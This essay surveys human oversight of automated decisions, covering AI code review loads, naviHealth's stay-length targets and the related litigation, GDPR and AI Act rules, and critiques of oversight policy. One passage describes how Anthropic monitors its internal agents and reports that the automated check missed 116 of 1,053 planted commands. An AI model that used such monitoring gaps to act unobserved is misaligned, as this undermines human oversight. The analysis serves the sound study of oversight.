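After an agent writes code, a colleague of the programmer may still review the proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this review at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

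The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a substantive review, one with a written comment from a person, fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The following table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests at the start.

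| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, and the amount they reviewed with comments also rose, but the amount that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers could carefully review only a fairly fixed number and approved the additional ones without comment. Such an approval isn't necessarily careless, for the same reason that approving a command isn't. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

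Automated review expanded from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many reversals. It may also be too early to tell, since these measures miss security holes and code that nobody can maintain two years later. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and review load.

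### Sampling what nobody has time to read

At a large enough scale, people can't spend even a few seconds reviewing each action. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 about its own use of agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. At ten seconds each, reviewing a billion decisions would take almost 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 17,000 people.

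Software checks the actions instead, and has blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system examines the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week go to people. A person can read 50 transcripts properly, but how well the human review works depends on which 50 the software picks.

A random sample of the others would help to check that. Suppose staff read 300 of the remaining transcripts and find nothing serious. They can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are serious, by a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size). Among almost 100,000 transcripts, however, 1 per cent is still about 1,000 a week, so a sample large enough to reveal a common error could still miss a rare one.

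Sampling is more practical for the claims agency, where errors are more common. Reviewing the 200 random claims a day suggested earlier would take 20 hours, or two and a half reviewers. This would correct few errors directly, so the agency would mainly use the sample to find where to change its rules or referrals.

People who choose which cases to review may find the work more interesting but learn less about the overall error rate. Faas and colleagues gave the statistics tutors a filter for selecting which of the AI assistant's conversations to read, which let them direct their effort and made the task more stimulating. But a tutor who picks only long conversations learns little about how often the short ones contain mistakes.

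### Fewer and better interruptions

Risk-based referral sends people the cases where an error would be most likely or most harmful. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug interaction information. One showed all its alerts the same way, and the other handled them differently by severity. Clinicians accepted 10 per cent of interaction alerts at the first hospital and 29 per cent at the second. For the most severe alerts, they accepted 34 per cent at the first and 100 per cent at the second. However, the second hospital's software did not let clinicians continue until they had removed one of the drugs, so the 100 per cent reflects that rule more than better attention. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

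In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. A person approving everything the software had already passed would therefore have added very little in that test. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, where there are fewer decisions and more reason to read each one.

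Reviewing decisions in batches can help or harm oversight. If 40 claims use the same new form, one reviewer can study the form once and then check all 40 faster. Cigna's doctors also worked in batches, but they saved time by not opening the individual files.

A more promising way to batch decisions is for a coding agent to present a plan, which the user approves or rejects as a whole before work starts. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of plans, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They evidently engage more with plans, though many rejections probably express a preference for another approach. Nobody has shown that reviewing plans helps people catch dangerous actions more often, and a plan may not mention a command that deletes a database.

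An organisation can also limit how much it sends to each reviewer. American laboratories that screen cervical smears for cancer have had such a limit since Congress passed a law in 1988, after newspapers reported that laboratories were rushing their screeners. A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, which allows nearly five minutes a slide.

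Automation later weakened the limit. When computers began to select the parts of each slide for a person to examine, regulators counted a slide examined only in those parts as half a slide, which raised the maximum to 200 a day. In 2013, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology reviewed evidence that screeners found fewer abnormalities at high speeds and recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per screener, about a third of the legal maximum. A legal maximum can therefore be far above the rate at which people work well, and an employer who treats it as a target will get poor screening even while complying with the law.

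He and colleagues recommend that software companies set targets for how much code gets reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. They did not test these measures. A cap on unreviewed code would slow some useful work. A company may reasonably accept that for its payment system but not for an internal dashboard.

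## Authority, responsibility and the law

A reviewer who has time to read every file may still be unable to change a decision. The power to change decisions depends on the software and the employer, who can take it away without changing the reviewer's job title.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and list four things a person needs to do it. If the model at the claims office has counted someone's wages twice, the reviewer needs a way to change the decision (causal power) and enough knowledge to recognise the error and choose a remedy (epistemic access). The reviewer also needs self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or hours of tedium can destroy. Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions,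 which here means wanting to get the claim right.

The operator's power over the system has to be real. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is a comment box that nobody reads. How much power the operator needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls, whereas an admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation and report problems to the supplier.

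Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) together make a person morally responsible, and that an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. They give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions software and overturns high rankings for applicants of colour. That person meets the first three conditions and is to blame for the result, but is useless as a safeguard.

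Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough, so the conditions are more useful for explaining failure than for predicting success. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, even though they had complete authority and presumably meant well. One could say they lacked epistemic access, but nobody would have known that before measuring their decisions.

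Employers affect all four conditions. A personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. Faas and colleagues accept that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but think satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. Performance targets can make such intentions less likely.

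### A target for nursing-home stays

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages care after a hospital stay for many of these plans. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million patients, and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, follow the patient's progress. They can approve more days, but only a company doctor can refuse them.

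Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, obtained internal documents on how naviHealth assessed its case managers. Their articles, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describe a 2022 target to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length the tool projected. For 2023 the company narrowed the margin to less than 1 per cent.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. One manager had 27 patients, including a man whose stay the tool estimated at 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days. A margin of 3 per cent would allow almost 14 extra days across the group, and a margin of 1 per cent fewer than five. One patient who needed another week would exceed the 1 per cent margin unless others left early. But the 2023 target counted short stays, such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital, which would have offset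 some of the longer ones.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, lost her job in 2023. She had missed both the target and paperwork deadlines, so it is unclear whether missing the target alone would have led to her dismissal. By these accounts, case managers kept the power to ask for more days but risked their jobs if they used it often.

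UnitedHealth rejected as false the claim that it used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. It said the target was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into why someone missed it and did not apply it to individual patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only the company's doctors refuse coverage, and that they judge each case by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company employs about 122 of these doctors and 2,000 case managers, whom it calls care coordinators.

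The two accounts are partly compatible. The company's doctors could decide every case on its merits even if the target influenced which cases reached them and what the case managers recommended. UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help schedule their reviews of a patient's stay, although it says the coordinators make the final choice of date. The tool can therefore affect when someone first asks whether payment should stop.

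Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue, on whether the company had kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the court granted at least part of the families' document requests in six of seven categories.

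UnitedHealth again denied the allegations in September, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced doctors' judgement.

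### Who takes the blame

Lynch told STAT that some relatives screamed at her over lost funding, although a doctor made the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the crew of Air France 447.

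The death in Tempe only partly fits her description. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had no say in Uber's decisions about emergency braking and staffing, but she was partly to blame because she could have looked at the road. The unfairness lies more in how little of the legal blame reached Uber.

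Rahwan argues for having somebody accountable because a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it. That is true, but the incentive works only on what the person can affect, and it can also make mistakes more likely. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a refusal has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, and the employer penalises a mistaken override three times as heavily as a mistaken approval of the model's decision. The expected penalty is then 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, for overriding the refusal and 0.6 for leaving it alone. A reviewer who wanted to avoid penalties would override only when more than 75 per cent sure that the model was wrong.

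Paperwork can create the same imbalance. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but warn that people who must file a report after every override may leave outputs alone when they can't think of a good explanation for changing them. An employer could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

*Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that a nominal role also weakens the incentive to be careful. In its experiment, participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. If reviewers at work feel the same way, naming them as accountable will do little to make them careful.

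Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, an operator and an employer are both responsible for a risk if both had the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce it. Rahwan's argument is strongest when accountability is shared in this way, so that the reviewer is accountable for how they read the file and the manager for how many files the reviewer had to read.

### Decisions based solely on automation

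Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

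An organisation could exploit the word "solely" by employing a clerk to click "confirm". In joint guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities took the view that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the score it had given her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making a decision, and the lender could not explain how the score was produced.

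The SCHUFA ruling doesn't set a percentage for "draws strongly". Frequent agreement between lender and score is relevant, but a lender who checks each case carefully might also agree with the score often. The German court in the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics. The Act permits more automated decisions than before but keeps the tightest limits for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. People can still contest significant automated decisions and ask for human intervention. Ministers can specify in regulations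 what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may change.

Some American rules reserve particular decisions for professionals. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has barred software from refusing health care as medically unnecessary, a decision that a licensed physician or another qualified professional has to make. UnitedHealth says that doctors make every refusal, which appears to meet that kind of requirement, but the staff who prepare the cases could still have a performance target.

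### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's working conditions more directly. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
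- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

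Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles but describe Article 14's list as a loose collection. It puts a specific item, a stop button, alongside a vague one, understanding a system's limits. It mentions only one of many psychological biases. It also refers to the system's output but not its input. This gap matters in practice because a claims reviewer could interpret "refuse" perfectly and still miss the double counting without access to the payslips. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act, although the threat of fines may encourage them.

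A target like the one STAT reported would be a good test of Article 26. An employer could hardly claim that staff had the necessary authority to depart from a tool if doing so put their jobs at risk. But the employer might reply, as UnitedHealth does, that the target was only one measure among several. No court has yet decided such a case under the Act.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

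### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and some require "meaningful" human review.

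Green's first objection is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. His second is that a rule may permit a faulty or controversial algorithm as long as somebody oversees it. If the oversight doesn't work, the rule has made the algorithm acceptable without making it safer. Agencies and suppliers can then pass the blame to junior staff, so the law creates the crumple zone Elish describes.

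He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should explain in writing why it is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights would fail at the first stage, whoever oversaw it. He does not want governments to abandon human oversight or ban algorithms altogether.

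For common errors, the agency could show a benefit from human review using a single day's claims, provided that independent experts established the right answer to each one. On the claims office's 500 referred claims, reviewers corrected 60 errors and introduced 30. If they were as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, a gap that large would arise only about once in 500 such days. A trial run with past claims could provide this evidence before the agency used the system to decide any claims.

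It is harder to test before adoption whether oversight helps with rare faults. The hotline workers in Allegheny County were most useful when the software was reading false zeros from the database, which nobody had expected. A trial before adoption would have missed that benefit unless the testers had thought to plant similar errors. A strict version of Green's rule could therefore reject oversight that limits the damage from rare faults because it adds nothing when the system is working normally.

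### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares much of Green's scepticism. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it describes twelve assumptions it considers mistaken and illustrates each with a case or a study. It does not offer this analysis as an interpretation of the law.

| Mistaken assumption | The supervisor's illustration |
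|---|---|
| The system will stay within expected conditions | A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, which missed serious illnesses |
| Automation does not influence people's judgement | Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions |
| A supervised decision is not automated | English police officers who often followed a reoffending score |
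| Operators have the authority to decide | Britain's exam-grading algorithm of 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
| Operators have the means to override | Polish job centres |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians misled by simple explanations of wrong advice |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police with too little training in a risk tool |
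| Operators are able to do the task | The death in Tempe |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australia's Robodebt scheme |

The exam grades are one of the weaker illustrations. The supervisor mentions an advisory group that could not change how the algorithm was applied. This was a failure of authority, but the group was not reviewing individual students' grades. The assumptions are also sometimes true, since people and machines can work better together and explanations can help, but it is a mistake to rely on either assumption without checking it.

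The Polish and Australian cases resemble the accounts of naviHealth's former staff. From 2014 to 2019, software at Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, Robodebt compared welfare recipients' declared incomes with tax records and sent debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number issued, and many did not check them properly.

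The EDPS recommends that operators have stable jobs, enough time for each review, and assurance that they will not be penalized for overriding the system. These recommendations are sensible, but an agency that adopted all of them would still need to measure whether its decisions had improved.

### Replies to the objections

One reply to Green is that the law has improved since his survey. The AI Act names automation bias and makes employers responsible for their reviewers' competence and authority. The second change is more useful because an employer can provide training and authority, and an inspector can check both. Awareness of a bias does not remove it, and Mackworth found that urging people to be attentive made no difference.

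The Act also moves some way towards Green's proposal. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they first use it, describe how they will oversee it, and notify a regulator of the result. But describing the oversight does not show that it works, and the public does not get to approve or reject the system.

Sterz and colleagues think it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before agreeing on what effective oversight is. They point out that operators have caught automated errors in practice, citing the Allegheny County study. This is a fair reply to the claim that oversight never works, but Green argues only that an agency should show it works in the case at hand. The four conditions Sterz and colleagues propose could help an agency design that test.

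Another reply is that human review has value even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it treats people with respect and gives them somebody to appeal to. Green accepts that justice in individual cases requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or context, and that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by algorithms. But he objects that policies invoke dignity without showing that oversight protects it.

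Reviewing appeals is a much better use of a reviewer's time than reviewing a random selection of cases, because the person affected chooses the case and can add facts that the model never had. Suppose a claims office automatically refuses 3,000 claims a day, 60 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 5 per cent of the others, the office receives 30 justified appeals and 147 unjustified ones. About 17 per cent of the appeals are then justified, whereas only 2 per cent of all the refusals were wrong. However, reviewing appeals does not help the other 30 wrongly refused claimants.

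An appeal also has to be decided in time. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020 and went to a nursing home, where UnitedHealthcare's algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. The insurer stopped paying soon after that, while she still could not put weight on the leg. Her family lost two appeals before a judge ruled in late November that the insurer should pay in full. By then she had gone home after nearly three months, with a bill of almost $40,000. An insurer that kept paying until an independent reviewer had decided would spare patients that risk, but it would also pay for some stays that Medicare should not have covered.
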